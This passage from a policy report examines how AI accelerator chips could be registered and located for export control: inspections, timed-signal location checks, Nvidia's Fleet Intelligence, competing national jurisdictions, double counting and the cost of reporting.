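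The allegations show only that counting boxes and reading labels is a weak kind of audit. Switching servers on is a stronger test, because a dummy can't run a program. If half the servers in a warehouse were dummies and an auditor tested five at random, the chance of finding at least one dummy would be 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. The auditor would need electricity, some technical help and the freedom to choose which servers to test. Having each chip prove its identity with a secret key would be better still, since a smuggler could otherwise put cheaper working chips in the dummies.

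### What inspectors can establish

Inspectors who test the chips provide the best evidence that those chips are in a particular building. Establishing this from any of the other four sources requires trusting the holder. Inspection is also the only source that works in a data center with no outside network connection, or on chips in a warehouse.

Inspectors can check where chips are only if the holder lets them in. Huang testified that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Megaspeed blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times. Nvidia did this in the summer of 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). A refusal does not reveal where the chips are, but a seller can respond by stopping supplies.

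Huang has also defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, saying that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of its chips and "counted every one," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. This doesn't necessarily contradict his testimony, since Nvidia could have gained access later. But a count is only accurate for the day it was made. In April 2026 the landlord of Megaspeed's Malaysian data center ended Megaspeed's contract and gave the 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. Any chips Megaspeed had there would have had to move or change hands, so an earlier count would no longer show where they were.

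The inspector's interests also affect how far location data can be trusted. Nvidia earns money from the customers it inspects, and proof of smuggling would embarrass it. A government inspector has less reason to overlook missing chips, but Commerce's export bureau has few inspectors and needs the host country's cooperation.

In 2026, three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software and geolocation. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and geolocation by timed signals met all four tests. Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

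The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. In every scenario, timed signals found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. This result comes from a cost model, and nobody has yet compared the two methods on a large number of real chips. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up a suspicious signal.

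### How timed signals work

Brass and Aarne (2024) explain timed signals in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip an unpredictable challenge, such as a random number. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored inside it and sends the answer back. The server checks the signature to confirm that the right chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took.

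No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometers a second. The signal has to go there and back, so the chip cannot be farther away than:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a reply takes 1 millisecond, the chip can be at most 150 kilometers away (300,000 kilometers per second × 0.001 seconds ÷ 2). If it takes 10 milliseconds, the limit is 1,500 kilometers. Time the chip spends calculating its answer counts as travel time, so a chip that needs a millisecond to sign the number will seem up to 150 kilometers farther away than it is.

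No reply can travel faster than light, so a fast one proves that the chip, or at least its secret key, is nearby. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy or the holder may be deliberately delaying the reply.

Internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route, which makes many accurately registered chips look farther away than they are. In an example from Brass and Aarne, a message from Moscow to New York traveled 11,050 kilometers, through Munich and Helsinki, although the cities are about 7,500 kilometers apart. Light also travels about a third slower in optical fiber than in a vacuum. If the reply took the same route back, the round trip would last at least 110 milliseconds, and the formula would place the chip anywhere within about 16,600 kilometers of the server, an area that covers most of the Earth.

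Officials could assume instead that signals travel no faster than they do in fiber. The limits would then shrink to 100 kilometers for a 1-millisecond reply and 1,000 kilometers for a 10-millisecond one. But a well-funded smuggler might find a faster link, and a chip could then pass the test from a place where it should fail. Using the speed of light in a vacuum avoids this risk but produces more false alarms. Based on some experiments with real network times, Brass and Aarne thought this approach might fail to confirm the location of a properly placed chip in more than half of cases.

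This failure rate is more manageable than it sounds, because chips at the same site usually share the same connections and so tend to pass or fail together. Officials could often deal with a whole data center at once by putting a timing server closer to it or by visiting it. Chips scattered among many small sites would be harder to deal with.

GPS would be accurate to within 3 to 100 meters, but its signals often don't reach the inside of a data center, and researchers have built a device for about $200 that fakes them. Internet addresses are no more secure, since a holder can route traffic through another country. Neither method is reliable on its own when the holder has a good reason to cheat.

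### Which places a reply can rule out

Officials who run a registry usually need to know whether a chip has left the country where it is supposed to be or, for American export control, whether it has reached China. How fast the chip must reply to the server depends on the distance to the place they want to rule out. In this table, the server and the chip are both in the first city, and the first three distances come from Brass and Aarne.

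| Chip and server | Place to rule out | Approximate distance | Reply must take less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gdańsk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 0.67 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | Singapore | 300 km | 2 ms |
| Seoul, South Korea | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 4 ms |
| Singapore | Hainan, China | 1,900 km | 12.7 ms |

Diversion to China is therefore relatively easy to rule out for chips in Southeast Asia. If the H100 in Johor answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it must be within 450 kilometers of the server, and all of China is much farther away. The same reply would not show that the chip was in Malaysia, because Singapore and some Indonesian islands are also well within that distance. Even a 1-millisecond reply would leave all three countries possible.

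After Firm B moved the chip to São Paulo in September, the Singapore server would have had to wait at least about 107 milliseconds for a reply, because the cities are some 16,000 kilometers apart. Officials in Singapore would have noticed the change without knowing where the chip had gone. A reply to a server in São Paulo within 2 milliseconds would have shown that the chip was within 300 kilometers of that server, and Brazil is the only country in that circle. With several servers, the chip must be where all the circles overlap, and software can estimate its most likely position there.

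Brass and Aarne report that recent techniques have reached a median error below 10 kilometers with many well-placed servers, but they give a range of about 10 to 1,000 kilometers for such methods in general. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle of that radius covers about 3,200 square kilometers, more than four times the area of Singapore, and could contain dozens of data centers.

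Timed signals can thus support a registry's country field much better than its site field. The registry could record the country with the date of the last reply that confirmed it, and the building separately, with the name of the operator who declared it and the date of the last inspection. An official would then see that a chip was certainly outside China yesterday, but that its address in Johor was based on an operator's statement from June.

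The method is cheap by industry standards. Brass and Aarne estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, or under $10 per chip for 100,000 chips. At the time, no one had run such a system to enforce the law, and the estimate would not cover investigating every failed test.

Signals can also be frequent enough to keep the country field current. If a chip has to respond every hour, nobody can fly it to China, use it there and bring it back without missing several challenges. But a missed challenge is ambiguous, because chips also break down and operators switch them off. If 2% of a company's 10,000 chips were offline at any time, officials would see 200 unresponsive chips on an ordinary day and would hardly notice another 50 that had been stolen. If most repairs take a few days, the stolen chips would be easy to spot after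 a month. A registry therefore needs a deadline after which the holder must explain why a chip isn't responding or show it to an inspector.

Checking location by timing signals also requires a full list of the chips that should answer. If a reseller diverts 1,000 servers before anyone has enrolled them, the timing system will not detect that they are missing. Sales records from an owner index could fill this gap, which is one reason Brass and Aarne suggest combining timed signals with a central registry.

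Public test results are scarce. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet the requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays his claim from an interview in MIT Technology Review, to which Nvidia did not respond. Nvidia's own product has since made "infeasible" hard to defend, but outsiders still can't judge how often it would be wrong.

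### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced the product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, mainly as a tool for managing data centers, and made it generally available free of charge in May 2026. In the design NVIDIA (2026) describes, the customer installs a small program, or agent, on each server. The agent collects data such as the chips' temperature, power use, errors and workload, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The customer can then see all its chips on one screen, even if they are in several data centers.

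The service also uses attestation, in which a chip produces a signed report about itself. A distant computer can use the report to check that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, the basic software that controls it. Attestation alone does not locate a chip, so Nvidia measures the delay in communications with servers it runs, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The location estimate therefore has the same limits as other timed signals, but the signature makes it harder for another machine to respond in the chip's place.

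Attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Voltgrid News, which relays a report in Tech Times. The H100 and H200 belong to the older Hopper generation. In late 2025, Nvidia was exploring support for Hopper and the still older Ampere chips. Unless Nvidia adds that support, a registry will have weaker evidence about many installed chips, including the H100 in Johor.

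On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Providers are supposed to use it to verify their chips' identity and location when the US Commerce Department's export bureau audits them. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will also keep checking chips at customers' sites after delivery.

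Before this, the main pressure to enroll came from Nvidia's partner program. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official partners, which gives them better access to scarce chips. Participation was otherwise voluntary, and Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement and did not list the chips it would cover, according to Voltgrid News. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership* points out that the company has not disclosed penalties or enforcement procedures either. Nvidia could presumably refuse to sell more chips to a provider that didn't comply, but this would not deter a firm set up for a single shipment. A university or manufacturer that bought servers for its own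 use would not be a neocloud, and chips from AMD or Google are outside the system.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center accelerators. No outsider has verified this figure, and Nvidia has not published a total to compare it with. A company spokesperson mentioned "tens of millions of GPUs in service in approved countries," according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. If that meant 20 million, the tool would cover 0.5% of them, but the spokesperson may have been counting other kinds of GPU as well. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, over four times the number that Fleet Intelligence covers. Such estimates are very uncertain because nobody can count undetected smuggling.

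For a registry, the system's most useful feature is that it does not rely on customers to report where their chips are. But the customer decides which servers get the agent, and Nvidia runs the service and the timing servers. Officials should treat the data as evidence from the manufacturer, and compare it with sales records to find chips that were sold but not enrolled. They could also ask for timing servers run by someone who does not sell chips.

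### Do tracking mechanisms make chips less secure?

Opponents object that someone might attack any channel through which a chip reports its position. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* adds that a chip's location reveals little about whom it serves. The Chinese government summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). China's cybersecurity regulator has asked whether such features could be back doors into secure systems, which Nvidia denies.

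Monitoring software has already leaked information. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava reported finding more than 12,000 GPUs worldwide through monitoring pages that anyone could open without a password. The pages came from the DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia monitoring tool separate from Fleet Intelligence, and gave each chip's exact model and unique identifier. Lava had also found a serious flaw that let an outsider crash the monitoring, which Nvidia has since fixed.

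Lava's search found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. The firm warned that such addresses are "not definitive," because traffic can pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere, and that it had not established any breach of export rules. The discovery was therefore weak evidence of location, but with a registry of chip identifiers, officials could have used it to look up the chips' last lawful buyers. The leaked information would also have helped a thief or a foreign intelligence service learn what equipment a company had.

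Supporters of location checks answer that a timed signal needs very little access. The chip signs a random number and returns it, without revealing what it is computing. Brass and Aarne describe the mechanism as a way for owners to prove roughly where their chips are, and say it would not permit invasive monitoring. Data centers kept offline for security could use on-site audits instead, an option that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, points to in the Chip Security Act.

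The same group claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* is weaker. It bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which restricts where a chip will work. That would stop the government from using the bill to demand a kill switch, but not stop a manufacturer from adding one. Brass and Aarne themselves discuss "region locking," which would disable or slow a chip whose location could not be verified, as a possible later step. It is therefore not unreasonable for a foreign buyer to worry that a location check might one day become a means of control.

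The security objection is strongest against systems that collect more than they need. To confirm a chip's country, a registry needs only a signed reply and the time it took. Fleet Intelligence also collects the chip's temperature and workload, which could reveal how busy a company is. Nvidia has published the agent's code, so customers can examine what it sends, but they still have to trust Nvidia's cloud service with the data. A leaked list of sites would be a separate danger.

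*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that location checks and similar mechanisms still need stronger protection against tampering, as well as privacy safeguards for chip owners. A government that wanted location checks soon could reduce the risk by limiting them to a signed reply, with no remote commands or workload data, and by letting independent experts attack the system before it became compulsory. The results of those attacks would also supply some of the missing test data.

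## Which government may claim a registered chip

If a Singapore company owns an H100 in Johor, Malaysia can claim the chip because it is on Malaysian soil, Singapore because of its owner, and the United States because Nvidia designed it in California. Inspectors can prove that the chip is in Johor, but that doesn't settle which country's register it belongs in.

### Territory, nationality and origin

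International law lets a state apply its laws on several grounds. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) discusses the two that matter most for data centers. The territorial principle lets a state regulate conduct that occurs within its borders or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act, so the United States could order an American cloud company to hand over records from a data center in Brazil.

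A claim based on territory is easier to enforce than one based on ownership. Malaysia can send police to a building in Johor or have its electricity cut off. Singapore can fine the company that owns the chips, but it needs Malaysia's permission to open a server there. Richardson and colleagues stress that a valid claim does not guarantee control, which also depends on a government's power to enforce it, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

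The United States also relies on the origin of the technology, which is not one of the traditional grounds. American export rules still apply to a product after its first sale, so a Malaysian company may need an American license to sell its chips to a Brazilian one. The rules also cover many goods made abroad with American technology, which matters for the H100 because TSMC makes it in Taiwan. In December 2024 Commerce's export bureau extended its rules to more foreign-made goods, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

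Chips built into a foreign server may still fall under these rules. American law normally exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American content. But the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that a re-exporter cannot use this exemption if it knows the server is going to a data center that gives restricted companies more computing power than section 744.24 allows.

Other governments have disputed claims based on origin before. In June 1982 President Reagan barred foreign companies from using American technology to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and Britain ordered several companies to honor their contracts. Reagan lifted the ban that November. Washington can defend its chip rules under the protective principle, which lets a state act against serious foreign threats to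 its security, and the bureau justifies the November 2026 rule by citing the danger of new weapons and cyberattacks. In practice, foreign companies obey the rules mainly because they want to keep buying American chips.

### Four governments and one cluster in Johor

Suppose, as before, that a Singapore company owns and runs 1,000 H100s in Johor and rents them all to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing firm.

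| Government | Ground for its claim | What it could demand | Main limit on its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | The chips and the customer's subsidiary are in Malaysia | A count, entry to the building, the customer's name | The owner's accounts are in Singapore |
| Singapore | The owner is a Singapore company | Purchase records, rental contracts, the owner's shareholders | It cannot inspect the building without Malaysia's consent |
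| United States | The chips use American technology | Licenses for shipping the chips and for the customer's access | It cannot inspect the building without Malaysia's consent |
| China | The customer's parent is Chinese | The parent's records, including those on its subsidiary | It has little hold on an owner with no business in China |

Most of these demands are compatible. One count of the servers could satisfy Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, and the owner could send all three the same list of serial numbers.

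The customer is more likely to cause a conflict. If Washington refuses a license for the rental, the owner has to cut the customer off, even though Malaysian law may allow it to continue. The customer could then sue for breach of contract, unless the contract allows for changes in export law. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 also lets Chinese companies sue those who help carry out certain foreign measures against them. An owner with assets in both China and the United States could therefore be punished whether or not it cut the customer off.

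The owner may also have trouble getting records. Under the American rule, the owner should find out who controls the customer, and some of the evidence may be in China. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The owner is neither, but the customer might still refuse to share the data for fear that it would reach the American government. American officials could then presume that the owner knew about a prohibited use.

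The governments may also disagree about where the chips should go next. If the owner lost its only customer, it might want to send the chips to São Paulo. It would need an American license for that, and Malaysia's trade minister wants restricted chips to stay in the country for domestic use.

### The same building, with and without a license

Part of the November 2026 rule depends on where chips are going. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also covers transfers within those countries. Commerce's export bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Officials will judge each application separately, considering how effective the country's export controls are and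 how well its government works with the bureau.

Under the exemption for American companies, the holder's nationality overrides the chip's location. These examples leave out any license that section 744.24 might require because of the recipient's customers.

| Recipient | Destination | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian cloud company | Johor | Yes |
| Malaysian subsidiary of an American company | Johor | No, if the monthly reports are filed |
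| Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company | Johor | Yes |
| Singapore company | Johor | Yes |
| Singapore company | Tokyo | No |

The first four recipients could have servers in the same hall. The Beijing company's subsidiary would need a license in Tokyo too, because an older rule restricts it based on its ultimate parent. The Singapore company would not, because the destination rule excludes Japan. For companies that are neither American nor restricted, the license requirement depends on the destination. An official therefore needs to know both the destination and the ultimate parent to tell whether a shipment needs a license.

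Summaries differ on who must file the monthly reports. According to Katten's guide, the American companies that receive the chips must file them. Greenberg Traurig says the exporter must, as does Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026), which specifies that the duty falls on whoever sells or transfers the equipment. If the exporter is responsible, the reports are sales records, and the American company in Johor does not have to confirm that its chips arrived.

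The exemption does not cover the data center's customers. If an American company owned the 1,000 H100s in Johor, it could receive them without a license but would still need one to rent them all to the Beijing firm's subsidiary.

The rule also gives companies a reason to rent from American firms. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, said it would affect anyone who wants to own chips, including telecom companies, research institutes and national AI projects, but he expected less effect on firms that rent from an American cloud provider. If many Malaysian buyers switched to renting, American companies would own more of the chips in Malaysia. A registry indexed by owner would then show computing power moving to the United States, even though the chips still went to Johor.

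The exemption may change. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions recent comments by President Trump about possible restrictions on American companies' data centers abroad, but it is unclear what policy he has in mind.

### How Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil responded

The rule puts pressure on governments as well as companies. Greenberg Traurig reports that the bureau will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. The US government could respond by imposing import restrictions, adding license requirements, or downgrading the country's export control status.

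Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on 25 November that "we will comply" with US curbs on AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. He said Malaysia was tightening its own controls and had not approved the shipments in question. But Washington describes three of the blacklisted companies as Malaysian, and his government accepts that description for only two. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the curbs could reduce the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, which assumes six months of disruption to data centers and the postponement of a quarter of construction.

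Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government would help American officials make checks but does not enforce other countries' export controls. It would act against companies that used Singapore to get around those controls, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. American officials had already made one such check at Megaspeed in June 2025.

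Wong also argued that sales figures exaggerate the number of chips in his country. According to 2025 figures, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1% of the chips were used there. He said most of the rest were recorded as sales to Singapore but went straight to other countries. A registry built from sellers' invoices could therefore greatly overstate Singapore's share unless it also recorded each chip's destination. For chips used in Singapore, Wong claimed his government knew "exactly how they are deployed" within data centers. If so, it already has much of what a location index would contain.

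Brazil's government set up a task force to assess the damage, according to Exame. The Brazilian software association ABES, which represents about 2,000 companies, complained that the exemption could disadvantage local companies against American subsidiaries. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, notes that the rule could also affect the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer. A Brazilian ministry might have to wait for Washington's approval to install chips in its own building, while an American cloud company in the same city would not.

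### How the index changes national totals

Researchers at Oxford have counted the places where customers can rent accelerators, first by territory and later by the nationality of the company running them. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins describe their first census, which they took in October 2023. They counted cloud regions, which are groups of connected data centers that a provider usually names after a nearby city. They listed every region of three American and three Chinese providers, using the companies' websites and customer interfaces, then noted which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent in each.

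They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips, including 27 regions in China, 22 in the United States, five in Singapore and one in Malaysia. But eight of the nine regions that offered the H100, then Nvidia's most powerful chip, were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands.

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) extended the method to nine providers that together held about 70% of the world market. They asked how much computing capacity was in each country, which country's companies owned the data centers and which country's vendors supplied the chips. They found 225 regions, 132 with accelerators, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives the counts by operator.

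| Regions with accelerators | By territory | By the provider's nationality |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union (territory) or Europe (providers) | 27 | 6 |
| Elsewhere | 57 | 0 |
| Total | 132 | 132 |

The United States has 20% of the regions on its territory, while American providers run 66%. The American share is higher still by the origin of the technology, since American companies supply more than 95% of the world's AI accelerators, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which draws on the Oxford work. The EU has slightly more regions on its territory than the United States, but European providers run only six. One European response, the Cloud and AI Development Act, combines tests of location and ownership. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes four tiers with different requirements for European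 ownership and location.

The zero in the table is partly a result of the method. All nine providers are American, Chinese or European, so a Malaysian provider could not have appeared in the last column. The counts also exclude private clusters and treat a region with a few hundred accelerators the same as one with 100,000. An OECD working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, has since adopted this method. According to a summary of that paper, *The geography of AI compute*, the method's main limitation is that it records the types of chip at each location but not the quantity. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States has 54% of the world's computing capacity, far above its 20% share of cloud regions.

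Richardson and colleagues studied 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States and tried to account for size. They searched 193 countries, found projects in 123, and recorded who operated each one. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, which the researchers used as a rough substitute for computing capacity. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects and 5% by value.

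These figures come from public announcements up to the third quarter of 2024. Projects worth 36% of the total had no identified operator, so the American-run share could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. A mandatory registry that recorded operators would narrow that range, which is now too wide for a government to know how much foreign computing power it could regulate through its own companies.

### Emails in Dublin and servers in Luxembourg

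Courts have faced a conflict between the place where data is stored and the nationality of the company that controls it. In December 2013 American investigators in a drug case obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused, arguing that an American warrant did not apply in Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft could retrieve the emails from within the United States. A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016.

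Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The Act requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The Supreme Court then dismissed the case as moot.

Under the act, who controls data matters more than where it is stored, but the act is a limited precedent for a chip registry. It covers customers' communications and records, and investigators still need a warrant or other legal process. They could use it to learn which customer had rented an American company's chips in Johor, but not to demand a monthly list of every chip there. Congress would have to pass a separate law to require such a list.

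Governments can also agree to limit a host country's authority over servers on its territory. In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement on a "data embassy", a set of servers in Luxembourg that holds copies of important Estonian government records in case of an attack or disaster in Estonia. Luxembourg treats the rented premises much like an embassy, and its officials may not enter without Estonia's consent.

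If Luxembourg indexed accelerators by location, it would have to decide whether to list any in Estonia's data embassy there. It could record the address and rely on Estonia for the number of accelerators, but its inspectors could not check that number. This hardly matters for a small government archive, but it would if a state obtained the same protection from inspection for 10,000 accelerators. An agreement of this kind should therefore settle in advance who reports the chips and who may count them.

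### Foreign law in Saudi Arabia, and computers in orbit

Saudi Arabia has considered offering such arrangements on a commercial scale. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 and took comments until 14 May. The draft described three kinds of hub, though a final law could differ. In the first, a foreign government could have a data center for its own use. In the second, an operator could run a data center under an agreement between Saudi Arabia and a foreign government. In the third, called a "virtual hub", a provider in Saudi Arabia could store customers' data under the law of an approved foreign country.

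Suppose a virtual hub in Riyadh held 5,000 H100s and applied Japanese law to its customers' data. Japanese courts could order the provider to disclose the data, but the building and its electricity supply would remain in Saudi Arabia, and American export rules would still apply to the chips. The virtual hub provisions deal with data and do not clearly change who may regulate the hardware, so Saudi Arabia could still list the chips in its own registry. Its power to demand the customers' names would depend on whether those counted as protected data.

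A computer in orbit is not on any country's territory. In November 2025 the American company Starcloud launched a satellite with an H100 on board. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, so updating a register each time it passed over a border would be absurd.

Space law avoids the problem because jurisdiction doesn't depend on a satellite's position. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Under a later convention, only a "launching state" may register the object, meaning a state that launches it, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. If more than one state qualifies, they must agree which one will register it.

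The country with jurisdiction over a satellite's chips may not be their owner's country. Suppose an American company launches a satellite from Florida with 100 accelerators aboard, and a Malaysian company buys it a year later. Malaysia was not a launching state, so the satellite would ordinarily stay on the American register. A chip registry indexed by owner would list the accelerators under Malaysia, even though the United States kept jurisdiction under the treaty. The simplest solution is to treat the state of registry as the chips' location and record the Malaysian owner separately.

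The United Nations' register of space objects would not be enough on its own to track AI chips in orbit. States must report a satellite's launch, orbit and general function, but not how many chips it carries. Nobody can inspect the hardware after launch, so officials would have to count the chips before then.

### Rules against double counting

Most chips are on the ground, where several governments may list the same ones. Suppose there were only 33,000 H100s in the world, divided like this:

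| Location | Malaysian owners | Singapore owners | American owners | Total by location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 2,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Singapore | 0 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| United States | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total by owner | 2,000 | 4,000 | 27,000 | 33,000 |

If Malaysia and Singapore counted by location and the United States by owner, their combined total would be 9,000 + 4,000 + 27,000, or 40,000, with the 7,000 American-owned chips in Southeast Asia counted twice. If all three governments switched methods, the total would be 2,000 + 4,000 + 20,000, or 26,000, and those 7,000 chips would not be counted at all. Undercounting is more dangerous for a treaty that limits computing power, because each government could report honestly while thousands of chips were left out of the world total.

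Governments can prevent both errors by publishing a separate total for each index and adding only totals of the same kind. They would also need a common rule for chips in transit, such as counting them in the country they left until the destination confirms their arrival. If registers record serial numbers, software can count each chip once even if several registers list it.

### Four ways to settle competing claims

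Governments could agree that each chip has one lead registry, as each aircraft does. The host country is the most practical choice because it can inspect the chips. In the Johor case, Malaysia would keep the main entry and send copies to Singapore and the United States. But both would then rely on Malaysia's records, and the Malaysian government does not yet know who is importing the chips. The United States would probably not give up its own records in exchange.

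The aircraft rule that the old entry must end before a new one begins would also need changing, because a chip shipped from Johor to São Paulo might spend several days in no register. It would be safer for Malaysia to keep its entry open until Brazil confirmed the chip had arrived.

Under mutual recognition, each government would keep its own claim but accept another's registration or inspection as meeting its requirements. A Singapore company could file once, in Malaysia, and Singapore would accept that filing. This works best between governments with similar standards. One model is the CLOUD Act, which lets the United States make agreements allowing each country's investigators to request data directly from the other's providers. These agreements can take years to come into force. The one with Britain was signed in 2019 and took effect in 2022, and the one with Australia was signed in 2021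 and took effect in 2024.

Countries subject to the American destination rule have a reason to seek recognition. The Commerce Department's export bureau already considers the quality of a country's controls when deciding on licenses, so a reliable Malaysian registry might help Malaysian applicants even without a formal agreement.

Shared identifiers require the least trust. Each government would keep its own register but use the same serial numbers for chips and the same codes for companies and sites. Banks and other firms already use the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code whose records can include a company's ultimate parent. Two governments could start with these codes and add others later. If one stopped cooperating, the other would still have its own register.

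The international registry that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could apply one set of rules to every chip and produce a world total directly. It would need a treaty that included the United States and China, and governments could stop sending updates in a political crisis, as they did under the arms control treaties. The registry is worth that effort mainly for an agreement to limit computing power worldwide. For export control and energy planning, governments could get most of the benefit from shared identifiers and a rule that the host country's entry counts toward the world total.

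None of these arrangements would help a company that receives contradictory orders from two governments. The CLOUD Act partly addresses this problem by letting a provider, in some cases, ask an American court to cancel or change an order that would make it break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States. The court weighs both countries' interests. A chip agreement could include a similar procedure and protect the owner from penalties until the court rules.

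## What reporting costs and who may see the data

If several governments claim jurisdiction over a company's chips, the company may have to report the same chips several times, in different formats and by different deadlines. Much of this work depends on the index, because it determines which changes the company has to report. The index also affects how much an outsider could learn from a leaked copy of the registry.

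### How many changes a company would report

Suppose a company owns 100,000 accelerators and runs them itself at four sites. Over a year it replaces 3,000 of them and moves another 2,000 between sites, or 5% of the total. It also sells 10,000 to an investor but keeps running them in the same racks.

| Chips to report | Index by owner | Index by location | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 replaced | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
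| 2,000 moved between the company's sites | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 sold in place | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Total | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

Without the sale, the company would have 5,000 changes to report under a location index or a linked registry. If officials asked only for monthly totals, the company would send 12 figures a year for each site, or 48 in all. But some movements don't show up in totals. If 200 chips leave a site in May and 200 others arrive, May's total is the same as April's.

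The number of changes overstates the work if companies can file in bulk, because 5,000 changes a year become 12 monthly files of about 417 lines. A clerk who took six minutes to type in each change would spend 500 hours a year. If the company's inventory system can produce the file and somebody spends two hours a month checking it, the work takes 24 hours a year. These times are assumptions, but a company with 100,000 chips almost certainly has such a system, if only to make warranty claims.

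Landlords would have more trouble reporting, because a colocation operator keeps records of its own power and cooling equipment but leaves server records to its tenants. To file for the building, the operator would have to collect a list from every tenant, probably in different formats, or send staff to count the servers.

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department's export bureau proposed quarterly reports on the largest clusters. It expected no more than 15 companies to pass its thresholds and estimated that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 a quarter. The estimate covers questions about model training and safety tests as well as clusters.

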